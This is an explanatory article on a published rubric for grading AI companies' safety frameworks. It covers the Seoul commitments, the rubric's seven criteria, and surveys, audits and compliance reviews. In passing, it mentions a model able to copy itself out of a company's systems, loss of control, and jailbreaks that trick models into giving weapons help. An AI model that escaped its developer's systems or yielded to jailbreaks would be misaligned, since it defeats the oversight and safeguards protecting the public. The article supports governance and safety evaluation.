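# The Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung grading rubric for AI safety frameworks

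## Safety frameworks and the case for grading them from outside

An AI safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping the risks of developing and deploying its most capable AI systems at an acceptable level. Each company writes its own framework and decides what "acceptable" means. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way for governments, researchers and civil society to judge these frameworks, by grading them from A to F on each of seven criteria. The paper appeared in September 2024, four months after sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to produce such frameworks.

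### What goes into a framework

Companies use different names for their safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, such as attacks with chemical or biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion of economic damage, and concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

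Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung find four components in a typical framework. In risk identification, the company works out how its systems could cause a catastrophe, describes threat models (accounts of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm), and sets the threshold at which each risk would become unacceptable. Risk assessment is the company's plan for finding out what a model can do, mainly through evaluations (tests for dangerous capabilities), and for deciding which results count as crossing a threshold. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards for each level of capability, including "red lines" at which the company must stop scaling or deploying a system until it has made the system safe. Risk governance covers who oversees the policy, how the company monitors compliance, and whom it tells about evaluation results. The exact number of components matters little, since Buhl, Bucknall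 and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, later merged identification and assessment and used three areas.

An if-then commitment links assessment to mitigation. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the basic form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Suppose a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The company may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company that can't manage this should neither deploy nor keep such a model until it can. Both safeguards matter because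 anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

This form of commitment also has a political advantage. People who expect the capability next year can support the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than running some tests.

The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 were less tidy than Karnofsky's example. OpenAI scored models by risk and allowed itself to deploy only those with a score of "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of mitigations, but left it to case-by-case judgment which mitigation went with which level. Anthropic undertook to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready in time. (That undertaking is gone. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report, Anthropic dropped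 it in February 2026, in a revision that Karnofsky led.)

There is no common standard for an acceptable level of risk, so a company could write a framework with all four components, follow it exactly, and still take risks that most outsiders would reject. Checking that the right headings are present won't reveal this, so someone has to judge the content.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories. Nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two are South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute).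 The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list the week before the Paris summit.

The promises, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), fall under three outcomes. The first is effective risk management. Companies promise to assess their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how their safeguards will keep risk below those thresholds. If no safeguard can do that, they are not to develop or deploy the model. The second outcome is accountability. Companies promise to keep their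 commitments and to assign the roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" needed to do so. The third is transparency. Companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Alaga and colleagues describe the rubric's three categories as roughly corresponding to these outcomes. Effectiveness (whether the framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptable) corresponds to managing risk, adherence (whether the company will follow it) to accountability, and assurance (whether third parties can give confidence on both points) to transparency. The match is loosest for assurance. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company could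 keep that promise by writing that no outsider takes part, an answer that should earn a poor grade under the rubric.

The commitments are voluntary. The signatories agreed to check for themselves whether a model had breached a threshold, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate", but they assigned no one to judge whether the published frameworks were any good. Ben Garfinkel directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung worked. He said in the UK government press release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. He later gave feedback on the rubric, which would give the public criteria for making that judgment.

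### The authors, and what they had to build on

GovAI is a nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and became independent in 2021, according to Murray and Schuett's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*. Its profiles of Jide Alaga, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) show that all three work close to both AI companies and regulators. Alaga later moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then to Google DeepMind. Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Schuett has a doctorate in law, leads GovAI's work on risk management and regularly advises AI companies and governments.

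They had four frameworks to look at. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, with METR's help. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a small developer of coding models, in July 2024. So thirteen of the sixteen Seoul signatories still owed a framework. (Magic had written one without having signed.)

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) had just set passages from the three larger companies' frameworks side by side, showing how much the companies had left to interpretation. For biological weapons, each company described its threshold with an adverb and gave no number to define it. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's was access that would "substantially increase" the risk.

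A few researchers had already assessed company policies, mostly against guidance that the UK government issued in October 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in that guidance and found that the companies fell short. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) examined only Anthropic's framework, but in more depth, using the seven recommendations they thought most important for reducing catastrophic risk.

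Their sharpest finding concerned Anthropic's tentative threshold for its highest safety level, which was the point at which the risk from AI misuse equalled the existing risk of misuse without AI. For a biological catastrophe, that existing risk may be about one in a hundred per year. Other industries and countries set the maximum tolerable frequency of accidents that kill a thousand people or more somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year, so the existing risk may be a hundred times the most lenient of these limits. It is also very uncertain, and a company could pick whichever estimate suited it.

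SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* credited OpenAI with planning to run safety tests at every doubling of effective computing power, while Anthropic planned to run them at every fourfold increase.

Only one earlier source, by the authors' count, had proposed general criteria for safety frameworks. Jack Titus set out nine in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a US government request for information. A framework, on this account, should:

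1. cover the full breadth of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet;
2. state how much risk the company accepts, in terms of likelihood and severity;
3. define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
4. describe the evaluation procedures in detail;
5. commit in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold;
6. contain mitigations that would really work against catastrophic risks;
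7. back its commitments with governance structures that make the company keep them;
8. provide for regular updates;
9. make most evaluation results and methods public for models above the lowest risk level.

Titus then compared the Anthropic and OpenAI policies with the list, and thought both were worth having but too vague and not cautious enough. OpenAI, for instance, promised that if a model reached "critical" risk, safeguards would bring the risk back down to "high". But one sign of "critical" risk was that the model could copy itself out of the company's systems under current security, and a model that can do that has already got past the other safeguards. Titus thought a company shouldn't train or possess a model close to that threshold.

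That is a good criticism, but it did not grade the frameworks. Alaga and colleagues say their rubric adds a way to distinguish levels of quality. Titus's criteria describe what a robust framework would have. No framework at the time met most of them, so a strict reading would have failed every company and shown little about which framework was better or whether a revision had helped. With six grades, an outsider can record that a framework is weak on one point, decent on another, and better than last year's version.

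Alaga and colleagues also put more emphasis than Titus on whether a company will do what it wrote, though they don't dwell on the change. Most of Titus's list concerns what the document should contain, and only the seventh item is squarely about follow-through, compared with three of the seven criteria in the Alaga rubric. The added emphasis seems right for a voluntary policy, though follow-through is also the part that outsiders are worst placed to see.

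### Four predictions about grading

The body of the paper gives four arguments for outside judgment, all of them forecasts about what companies, regulators or the public would do with the grades. The executive summary adds a fifth, that devising a grading scheme helps the industry work out best practices.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung argue that graders will find shortcomings, which companies can then fix. They expect many shortcomings because it is extremely difficult to keep the risks of future systems acceptable with high confidence, and they compare grading to peer review in science. By September 2024, earlier reviews had already given this prediction some support. It's less clear that the grades themselves help. Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose not to score Anthropic, but their point about thresholds was still specific enough to act on.

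The prediction of a "race to the top" depends much more on the grades. Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible, so a poor grade would embarrass them, especially if a rival got a better one. Companies would improve their frameworks in response, and standards would rise across the industry. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung think this is most likely if the grades are public and people regard the grading as legitimate. It also seems necessary that the embarrassment of a bad grade outweigh the expense of a better framework. A company under competitive pressure has reason to prefer easy improvements, such as rewording a vague threshold, to expensive ones, such as protecting model weights against a hostile state.

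Karnofsky also uses the phrase "race to the top", but for a mechanism that would put more pressure on companies than grades alone, which threaten only their reputations. If companies could build powerful models only with strong safeguards in place, they would have to compete on safeguards to compete at all.

The regulatory argument for grading is that governments may one day require safety frameworks, and regulators will then need to know how to assess them. Alaga and colleagues note that this holds under two styles of regulation. If the law prescribes a particular framework, the regulator must check that the company complies with it. If the law only requires companies to keep risk acceptable, the regulator must work out whether a given framework would achieve that, which is much closer to what a grader does with the rubric. These skills take time to build, so the argument is that regulators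 should start practising early. Titus worried, by contrast, that companies that look safety-conscious may make regulation seem less urgent. Good grades from respected outsiders could plausibly add to that effect.

Finally, grades would inform the public. Most people can't evaluate a policy about model evaluations and weight security, and companies may engage in "safety washing", presenting their frameworks as better than they are. Journalists and voters could use a letter grade from independent experts. The grade is less informative if the experts see only the published document, because they can identify a framework with little substance but will have a harder time detecting that a company ignores a well-written one.

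The principle underlying the forecasts, which the authors state in their conclusion, is that companies should not "grade their own homework". They argue that even a company wholeheartedly trying to write a good framework may have blind spots, and that outsiders need some reason beyond the company's word to trust its efforts. They want governments to have the final say on whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society. As of September 2024, no government had taken on that role for the Seoul frameworks, so the authors addressed the rubric to researchers and civil society organisations as well.

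## The seven criteria and their 21 indicators

Under each of the seven criteria, Alaga and colleagues list two to four narrower questions, called indicators, to help graders choose a letter grade.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the commitments keep risk acceptable if the company kept them? | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
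| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would the framework still work if risks changed or some measures failed? | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it has promised? | Commitment difficulty; developer competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Are staff likely to carry out the commitments as intended? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
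| Adherence | Empowerment | Do those staff have the means and the independence they need? | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders tell what the company will do, and why? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Has the company committed to regular checks by third parties? | Expert review; implementation audits |

Larch, an invented company, commits that if its tests show a model substantially helps novices make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until its security can stop criminal groups from stealing the weights. This responsible-sounding commitment would do well on some criteria and badly on others.

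### Effectiveness

Credibility is whether the commitments would keep risk acceptable if the company followed all of them. Graders look first at causal pathways, the steps by which a safety measure should prevent a harm. Larch's pathways have a gap. Strong security stops a criminal from stealing the model, but Larch has promised nothing to prevent a novice from opening an account after release and trying to persuade the model to help.

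Empirical evidence for the pathways might come from controlled experiments or case studies, and it counts for more if other scientists have reviewed and replicated it. Alaga and colleagues admit that such evidence often won't exist yet, and that findings from other industries may not apply to AI. Evidence is scarce even for biological weapons, which companies have studied more than most threats. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

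Expert opinion is weaker evidence. If scholars and practitioners agree that the pathways are plausible, the framework probably represents the state of the art. But experts may share a bias, and the state of the art may not be good enough.

For that reason Alaga and colleagues measure credibility against the aim of acceptable risk, and not against what other companies do. A company could follow every current best practice and still earn a poor grade, because the industry may not yet know how to keep the risk acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give some idea of how large the difference can be. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and worked out that a company copying the best competitor on every criterion would still score only 54%. (This score reflects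 what companies have written down, so it is not a measure of risk.)

A common practice can also be a bad one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models. A company might relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, reasoning that this leaves the world no worse off. This reasoning fails if risk grows with the number of people using poorly guarded models, or if people can do more harm with two such models than with one. It also requires the company to know how good its rival's safeguards are, which is hard to find out. A grader who went by industry norms might accept the practice because it is common, while one who went by acceptable risk would want to know how much total risk it leads to.

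Acceptable risk is hard to use as a yardstick because few companies say what level they accept. Stelling and colleagues report that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The grader therefore has to supply a level. Two graders could agree on every fact about Larch and still disagree about its credibility because one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other.

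### An objection to all the leading frameworks

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, published a much harsher judgment, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In it, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The views are their own, not MIRI's. Their argument is a good test of what credibility requires.

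To claim that a risk is acceptable, a company needs an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards and a level it would accept. None of the five companies stated such a level in numbers or described a process for producing probabilities. They listed the threats they could foresee and planned to test for those. But tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. The companies made little or no allowance for tests that miss a dangerous capability, and little for threats they had not foreseen.

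Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding isn't evidence of low risk. They add that a company could show that each omitted threat carried little risk without showing that their combined risk was small.

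This objection exposes a weakness in the indicators. Meta covered only catastrophes whose causal pathway it could identify and partly simulate. A grader checking causal pathways might therefore be satisfied with everything Meta covered and never consider the catastrophes it left out. The criterion itself does not exclude them, because harm from an unforeseen threat still counts towards total risk. If Collman and colleagues are right, all five frameworks deserve a poor grade for credibility, however carefully the companies dealt with the threats they listed.

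Collman and colleagues accept that any number for unknown threats would be a guess, but think a guess is still worth having. A 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance, and once a company publishes its estimate, other people can challenge it. They also believe that artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but people who disagree could still want the estimate. Grading it is the harder problem, because a company could publish a reassuringly low number and outsiders would have little to check it against. The number should therefore earn credit only if the reasoning behind it is sound.

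### Robustness against surprises

Alaga and colleagues address unforeseen threats mainly under the robustness criterion. They expect that some threat models will be wrong, some tests will miss dangerous capabilities, and some safeguards will work less well than companies hope.

A company can prepare for this with safety margins, either by acting before a model reaches a threshold or by using stronger measures than the threshold calls for. It can also build in redundancies, using several complementary methods so that one can fail without disaster. It can stress test the framework for weak points, for instance by imagining that the framework has failed and working out why, considering worst cases, or inviting outsiders to attack its assumptions. The company should also keep revising the framework as knowledge improves. Ideally, it states the conditions under which the framework is valid and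 the points at which it must update the framework before carrying on.

Larch has almost none of this. It acts only when its tests show danger, so a model whose danger they miss keeps ordinary security. That could easily happen if the tests cover only knowledge of biology. Collman and colleagues point out that a model could also enable an engineered pathogen through a strong ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate over long periods. And because Larch's promise takes effect only at release, a finished model could sit on its servers for months while criminals tried to steal it. A better promise would be to tighten security as soon as a model in training came close to the threshold.

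More robustness isn't always better, because the burden of an extra safeguard can outweigh the reduction in risk, and Alaga and colleagues tell graders to allow for this. Frequent revision isn't always a good sign either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Its changelog, which goes back to 2023, helps graders follow the changes, but they still have to judge them, because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions have made commitments weaker or vaguer.

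### Adherence

An effective framework does nothing if the company doesn't follow it, and outsiders often can't see whether it does.

For feasibility, the grader considers how difficult the commitments are, including whether the necessary technology exists or will exist by the time the company needs it, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. The grader then looks at the developer's competence, including its record on similar work and any partners or new staff who could fill gaps. The company must also commit enough time, money and talent. If a promise depends on unusual collaborations or favourable treatment by regulators, the company also needs social and political capital. Alaga and colleagues want to keep companies from relying on a safeguard and then discovering that they can't build it.

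If Larch had an experienced security team with a large budget, and had already kept organised criminals out of a similar system, it would score well on feasibility, even though the security it commits to would not keep out novices.

Compliance is about whether staff will carry out the commitments even when doing so is tedious. Each task needs an owner, because safety work involves many departments and everyone may otherwise assume that somebody else is doing it. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic made its models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters.

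The other compliance indicators are incentives, such as recognition for good work and penalties for ignoring the rules; monitoring, through performance targets, drills and protected whistleblowing; and oversight by people who don't implement the framework. Suppose Larch does all of this properly. Its head of security is responsible for the commitment and loses her bonus if she doesn't meet it, she reports progress every month, and a separate risk committee checks her work.

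Larch could still fail on empowerment. If the head of security needs the product chief's approval to hire an engineer or delay a release, she has a strong motive to keep the promise but no power to do so. Graders therefore check whether the people doing the work can get the time, training, money and information they need without excessive bureaucracy, and whether they have enough autonomy to resist colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. Separating empowerment from compliance seems useful because a remedy for one may not fix the other. For example, a bigger bonus won't help an employee whose boss can overrule her.

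### Assurance

Under transparency, clarity means that the framework's language should be understandable, precise, concise and consistent. Comprehensiveness concerns how much the company discloses, including how it identifies risks and what counts as passing a test. A third party should be able to implement the framework from the description alone, much as a scientist should be able to replicate an experiment. The company should also explain its reasoning, such as why it thinks a particular safeguard is enough for a particular capability. One table in the paper mistakenly prints the comprehensiveness question next to clarity, but the body text treats the two separately.

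Unclear language can confuse a company's own staff as well as outsiders. Karnofsky recalls that some people at Anthropic thought the security standard then in force required the company to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it required much less. The stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and the looser one, in his view, wasn't very ambitious.

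Larch's commitment is short and free of jargon, which helps its clarity. A journalist could understand it but couldn't tell when Larch had broken it, because Larch hasn't explained how much help is "substantial" or how capable a criminal group it has in mind, and has given no pass mark for its tests. Larch also gives no reasons for thinking that its security would suffice.

External scrutiny comes in two forms. In an expert review, independent specialists judge whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. They should do this during drafting and at each update. In an implementation audit, third parties check whether the company is following the framework, perhaps once a year. Suppose Larch hires a firm to attack its systems every year and report whether the promised security is in place. This implementation audit is valuable, but the firm would not notice that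 novices could misuse the released model, because it was not asked to review the commitment itself.

Anthropic's arrangements under version 3.0 of its policy were similarly uneven. A third party was to check compliance with the main procedural commitments every year. But Williams and Freund explain that an independent party had to review the company's risk reports only if they covered a "highly capable" model, which was a very high bar, and that the company had significantly redacted the reports.

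### Tensions and overlaps

A company can improve its feasibility grade by promising less, because none of the three feasibility indicators penalises easy commitments. But it may need harder commitments to do well on credibility. Suppose Larch promises security that would stop the best-resourced hostile states. On paper, this greatly reduces the risk from theft, but it also makes the framework much less feasible. RAND, a research organisation whose work Karnofsky cites, considers the highest of its security levels currently impossible to achieve.

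Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is very close to the aim graders use to judge credibility. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and changed security against state-level thieves from its own commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

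Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in the time available without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. The old commitment also gave the people assessing risk a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because otherwise the company would have had to slow down or stop. Karnofsky says that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls as a result, but prefers goals that are "ambitious but achievable" to goals derived from an acceptable level of risk.

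Under the rubric, this revision should raise Anthropic's feasibility grade and lower its credibility grade. Williams and Freund (Freund co-wrote the rubric) disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively, partly because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to make commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. Separate grades are useful here because they show both facts. A high feasibility grade is good only if the commitments are worth keeping. Karnofsky's point about pressure suggests that an infeasible commitment can do more harm than the separate criteria imply, since it gives a company a reason to misjudge its own tests.

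Some of the indicators overlap. Resources appear under both feasibility, where the grader considers whether the company has allocated enough, and empowerment, where the grader considers whether staff can access them. A company can satisfy the first without the second. Larch, for example, has a large budget that its head of security can't freely spend. But a company that spends too little will probably lose marks under both criteria for the same failing. Expert opinion, under credibility, and expert review, under external scrutiny, are also easy to confuse. If a company commissioned a thorough review in which every expert called the framework inadequate, it should do well on expert review and badly on expert opinion.

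Alaga and colleagues want frameworks to be living documents, but a company that can rewrite its commitments whenever they become inconvenient can avoid ever breaking them. A grader who looks only at the current version could find full compliance with a commitment that the company had just weakened.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are unlikely to be exhaustive because frameworks are so new. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raised several problems that have no indicator of their own. Companies tend to assess each model separately, though an attacker might combine several models that are safe individually. Anthropic's first framework covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, which left out indirect routes such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely. The rubric also has no indicator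 for how a company's safeguards compare with its competitors'.

A grader could assess all of these under credibility, because each affects whether the total risk is acceptable. But a criterion that broad gives the grader little guidance on what to look for, and Stelling and colleagues complain that such high-level criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them.

Kasirzadeh also suggests linking developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their risk classifications, which would give a company reason not to rate a dangerous model as safe. This suggestion is harder to place in the rubric, because the incentives indicator covers the staff who implement a framework but not what the company itself stands to lose by ignoring it. For a voluntary policy, the company's potential losses may matter more than staff bonuses.

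## How grades are given and combined

A grader gives each of the seven criteria a letter grade. Alaga and colleagues considered grading each of the 21 indicators, but thought this would often take too long. They also thought that a single overall grade, or one for each category, would lose important nuances.

The grader chooses a letter grade by judging how far the framework meets the criterion, how much it could be improved, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

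| Grade | Meets the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort relative to the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold standard) | Fully | Marginal | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly | Minor areas | Appears commensurate |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable areas | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially | Major areas | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally | Weaknesses that call the framework's overall quality into question | Clearly not commensurate |
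| F (substandard) | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from commensurate |

The highest and lowest grades are fairly easy to recognise. Few graders would dispute an F for external scrutiny if a framework never mentions outside reviewers. The middle grades are harder, as Alaga and colleagues admit. Choosing between C and D means deciding whether the shortcomings are "notable" or "major", and whether the framework meets the core of the criterion or only part of it, but nobody has specified which aspects are core. Larch, the invented company from the previous section, writes clearly but gives no pass marks for its tests. A grader who thinks clear language is the core of transparency might give it a C, while one who cares more about pass marks might give it a D.

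The three tests can also lead to different grades. A company might spend heavily on protecting its model weights from hostile states and fail because nobody yet knows how to do it. It may deserve an A for effort but a D for the result. The rubric has no rule for this case. For the two effectiveness criteria, the result should probably count for more, since effort alone doesn't make a model safer.

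Worked examples would help graders mark consistently, as sample essays do for teachers. The only grades in the paper are for five invented frameworks, whose contents are not described.

### Surveys and Delphi studies

A survey takes the fewest resources of the ways to apply the rubric. The organisers ask independent experts from government, universities and civil society to grade each framework on each criterion. The questions briefly describe the criteria and list their indicators, and the experts can add reasons, doubts and suggestions. The organisers then average the grades for each criterion and report how much they varied. Alaga and colleagues would ideally want more than 20 participants, but expect organisers will often have to settle for fewer because relevant expertise is scarce and the survey takes time.

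Grading many frameworks takes a lot of time. An expert grading the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored would have to give 84 grades, or 252 if the organisers asked for a grade on every indicator.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Ten Cs and ten Ds average to halfway between C and D, and so do ten As and ten Fs, although the experts disagree far more in the second case. The variance distinguishes the two cases, and the experts' written reasons may show whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable.

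A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The organisers then send the experts the combined grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons, hold a workshop to discuss them, and let the experts change their grades. They may repeat the process until the experts agree.

Discussion should help most when some of the experts have missed something. For example, if half the panel gives Larch a B for credibility because its security is strong, and someone then points out that its commitment does nothing to stop novices, those experts should lower their grades. Discussion is less useful when two experts accept different levels of risk. If their grades converge anyway, one may have deferred to the other. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the "leading" experts rather than the strongest arguments. The anonymous summaries offer some protection against this, but the workshop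 weakens it because participants can hear who is arguing for what. Workshops are also hard to schedule, which can lead to low response rates.

### What confidential access adds

In an audit, the graders use the same criteria and letter grades, but the company gives them confidential information. They might interview key staff, read financial documents, and visit the offices to run or observe safety tests. They will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The company can commission a university, a civil society organisation or an audit firm, or assemble a group of individual experts. An audit takes much longer than a survey or Delphi study and may cost more. It also works only if the company cooperates.

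Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Transparency is the easiest criterion to judge from a public document, because it concerns what outsiders can learn from that document. Graders can also check whether the document promises outside reviews, includes safety margins or explains when the company will revise its commitments. These checks cover much of external scrutiny and robustness.

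Larch's framework doesn't show whether its security team is competent, whether managers enforce the bonus rules, or how often the product chief has overruled the head of security, whom an auditor can ask. Credibility can be partly judged from the framework, because a company may publish its causal pathways but not the supporting test results.

Someone who grades empowerment from the document alone is grading what the company has promised about empowerment. The survey will still produce a letter grade, and readers won't be able to tell how little evidence supports it. Organisers could let experts answer "can't tell", which the A to F scale doesn't allow.

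Even an auditor who has read every document must judge what counts as robust or feasible. Alaga and colleagues regard this subjectivity as partly deliberate, because it is hard to specify what a good framework contains. They accept that graders may be inconsistent, and they invite others to develop indicators that are easier to assess. The paper reports no trial in which several people grade the same real framework, so it is unclear how inconsistent graders would be. Such a trial would cost little compared with an audit. If graders often differed by two letters, a one-letter gap between two companies would be very weak evidence that one had the better framework.

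The scarcity of experts also makes independence harder to achieve. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Survey organisers would need a similar rule.

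### From audits to compliance reviews

Two of the rubric's three authors have since returned to the audit idea. Schuett co-wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), which sets out how an outside party could check whether a company follows its own framework. This compliance review is much like the rubric's implementation audit. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough.

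It isn't obvious who should do the work. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for their experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but thought they knew little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research knew the models well but had never conducted a compliance review. One solution is to hire an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluator.

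The reviewer then has to make vague commitments checkable, for example by breaking each one down into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give five sample controls for keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. These include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threat models, and a meeting after each release. Two reviewers should rarely disagree about whether a meeting took place, so controls reduce the rubric's problem with subjectivity. Reviewers still need judgment, because a company could hold every meeting and still have a safety case that is wrong.

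Homewood and colleagues also describe reviews ranging from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts and board minutes whenever the company chooses to commission a review. The company announces that the review happened but does not delay any actions if it goes badly. In the comprehensive version, reviewers come every year, interview staff and examine technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the minimalist version, or something between the two, for their first review. The minimalist version would do little to improve a grade for compliance or empowerment, since an organisation chart shows only who is responsible on paper.

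Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems that they have kept from senior managers, but they may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from the next release. Reviewers may be lenient with a large client they want to keep. They can also be a security risk, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

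The rubric also allows companies to use internal auditors, which could help them keep more of their secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and has wide access to internal information. An in-house team raises more concerns about independence than an outside firm, and Brundage and colleagues don't think internal auditors can provide credible assurance on their own. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone's assurance work yet covered compliance with safety frameworks.

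### How much an audit can rule out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues, including Anderljung and Schuett (listed as Jonas Freund), want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. They also want auditors to look at the whole company. An auditor could correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous model that only its staff use.

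Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance because audits vary widely in depth. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Approximate cost | Feasible (as seen in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Typically a few weeks | Remote access to one system, some internal information, and largely the company's word | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
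| Moderate | Months | Deeper access, internal documents, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

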